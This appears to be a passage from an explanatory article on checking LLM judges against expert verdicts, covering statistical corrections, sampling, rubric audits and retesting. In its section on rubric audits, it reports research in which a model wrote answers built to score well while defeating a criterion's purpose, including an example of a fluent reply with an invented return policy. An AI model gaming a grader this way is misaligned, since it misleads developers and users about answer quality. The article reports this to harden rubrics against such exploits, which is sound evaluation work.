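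true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 80% of answers, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, the estimated share of good answers is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. If 769 of 1,000 answers are good, the judge passes 95% of those (731) and 30% of the 231 bad ones (69), for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

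This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It corrects the total but not the individual verdicts, so the 69 bad answers would still reach patients.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator approaches zero. In Im's study of customer service agents, GPT-4.1-mini passed nearly everything, with a sensitivity of about 98.5% and a specificity of about 8%. The denominator would be only 0.06, so any sampling error in the judge's pass rate would become about 16 times larger.

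### Prediction-powered inference

The corrected rate needs an uncertainty range, since it depends on a limited number of expert verdicts. Prediction-powered inference provides one by combining many judge verdicts with a few expert ones. For a pass rate, with each pass counted as 1 and each fail as 0:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + average of (expert verdict − judge verdict) on the shared sample

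standard error = √(variance of judge verdicts / all answers + variance of (expert verdict − judge verdict) / shared sample)

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers and passes 80%. The dietitians grade a random 200 of them and pass 154. The judge passes 160 of the same 200, failing 8 good answers and passing 14 bad ones. The average difference is (154 − 160) / 200 = −0.03. Adding this to the judge's 80% again gives an estimate of 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 82%.

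The dietitians' 200 verdicts alone would give a range of 71% to 83%. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts narrows this range about as much as another 115 expert verdicts would. The gain is useful, but the judge's mistakes limit how much its extra verdicts can add. Even with ideal weighting, a judge's verdicts must have a correlation of about 0.71 with the experts' for each expert verdict to be as informative as two would be alone.

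The Rogan–Gladen formula does worse on these data. Its interval is about 71% to 83%, no narrower than the one from the dietitians alone. However, the clinic can reuse the error rates later without new expert verdicts. If the judge's pass rate rose to 86%, the estimated true rate would rise from 77% to 86%. This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and a new chatbot may make mistakes that are harder for the judge to spot.

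How the clinic chooses its sample also matters. When most answers pass, a random sample contains few failures, so it gives little information about how the judge handles them. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, instead balanced its sample by the judge's verdict, because the judge had marked about 79% of facts as supported. When both annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was too lenient 87% to 94% of the time.

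But a balanced sample gives misleading error rates unless the developer adjusts for the balancing. If the clinic's dietitians grade 100 answers that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, they will find about 91 good answers in the first group and 20 in the second. The apparent sensitivity is 91/111, or 82%, and the apparent specificity is 80/89, or 90%. Putting those into the formula gives an estimate of 97% for the true pass rate. The correct figure is 77%, found by weighting each group by its share of all answers (0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.77).

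These corrections cannot fix doubtful expert verdicts. Guerdan and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference usually treats one human rating per item as correct, so forced choices bias it too. The corrections also require the sampled answers and experts to resemble those the developer cares about. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes an adjustment for when they don't, combining human ratings with ratings from a model told to answer as particular kinds of people.

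### Checking the criteria themselves

If the experts grade answers only with the developer's rubric, a judge can pass every test above even if the rubric omits something important. To find such gaps, a developer needs expert opinions that don't depend on the rubric.

The simplest way to check a rubric against expert judgement is to have the experts explain their verdicts before they see the rubric, then match each reason to a criterion. In the clinic's original example, half of the dietitians' 40 rejections would have no matching criterion, because the rubric doesn't mention potassium. The clinic should also look for criteria that match nobody's reasons, but it shouldn't delete them automatically, because a rule about a rare drug interaction may be essential even if none of the sampled answers broke it.

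Another check is whether the experts' own marks on each criterion predict which answers they prefer overall. This helps distinguish a faulty rubric from a judge that misapplies a good one. The acceptance test for Hyperscribe rubrics was a narrow version of this check, using only the best and worst notes.

Even with the right criteria, the marks may predict preferences poorly because of how the points are combined. A weighted sum is a poor way to account for a single fatal mistake like those Epoch AI found in its models' work, so the developer may need a rule that one such mistake fails the answer.

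LLM judges don't necessarily base their overall verdicts on the rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts could be explained by its scores on the individual criteria. For one judge, more than 90% remained unexplained. A developer reading that judge's scores for accuracy and clarity would have learned little about why it preferred one answer to another.

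*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader audit that uses people's preferences between pairs of answers. It checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether judges apply them consistently, whether the criteria help a judge predict people's preferences, and whether an answer can score well while defeating a criterion's purpose. For example, a vague rubric that asks for helpful and factual answers may reward a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days.

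None of the six methods compared for producing rubrics was best on every check. The rubrics on which judges agreed most were not the hardest to exploit, so agreement was a poor guide to how easily a chatbot could game the score.

Roy and colleagues also tried two repairs. The first kept a criterion only if the answers people preferred usually scored higher on it. A criterion about length, for instance, may give the two answers in many pairs different scores but favour the preferred one only half the time. Dropping such criteria raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, a modest gain. This repair uses data on human preferences, unlike repairs that use only disagreements among judges.

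The second repair made criteria harder to exploit. One model wrote answers designed to score well while violating a criterion's intent, and another checked whether they did. Rewriting the weak criteria, for example by capping the score of answers with a certain fault, reduced successful exploits from 46.4% to 36.0% of attempts. Agreement among the judges hardly changed.

These experiments used preferences from general datasets, but the clinic would need its dietitians' preferences. If patients prefer the taste of recipes with a salt substitute, an audit based on their choices could remove the criterion that protects them.

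### When to test again

A passing result applies only to the judge, prompt, rubric and kind of answers tested. The developer should repeat the test after changing any of these. At MagicSchool, upgrading the model behind one judge made its pass rate collapse.

A new version of the chatbot can matter as much as a new judge. It may write longer or more persuasive answers, or stop making the mistakes that the judge was good at catching. Rerunning the judge on a stored set of expert-graded answers is an easy way to detect changes in the judge, but those answers come from the old chatbot, so the clinic would also need dietitians to grade some answers from the new one.

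Using a judge in another field or language also requires new expert verdicts. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each field separately and reporting how many the judge passes. Five fields with three experts each give 15 comparisons, and the correction for repeated testing should cover them all. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes researchers who checked a judge in English and then relied on it in French, German, Italian and Chinese. Others used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu and Yorùbá, and treated its preferences as correct without testing them.

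Google's October 2026 guidance includes some of these checks. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google advises developers to run a judge several times on the same output, measure its agreement with experts using statistics that correct for chance, and use more than one judge. Google also recommends giving each criterion to a separate judge, which fits Huynh's finding that judges did much better when answering one question at a time.

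The advice to use several models is weaker. Google suggests that checking for consensus between at least two models can help teams notice when evaluation quality declines, without immediate human review. Disagreement is a good reason to call in an expert, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.
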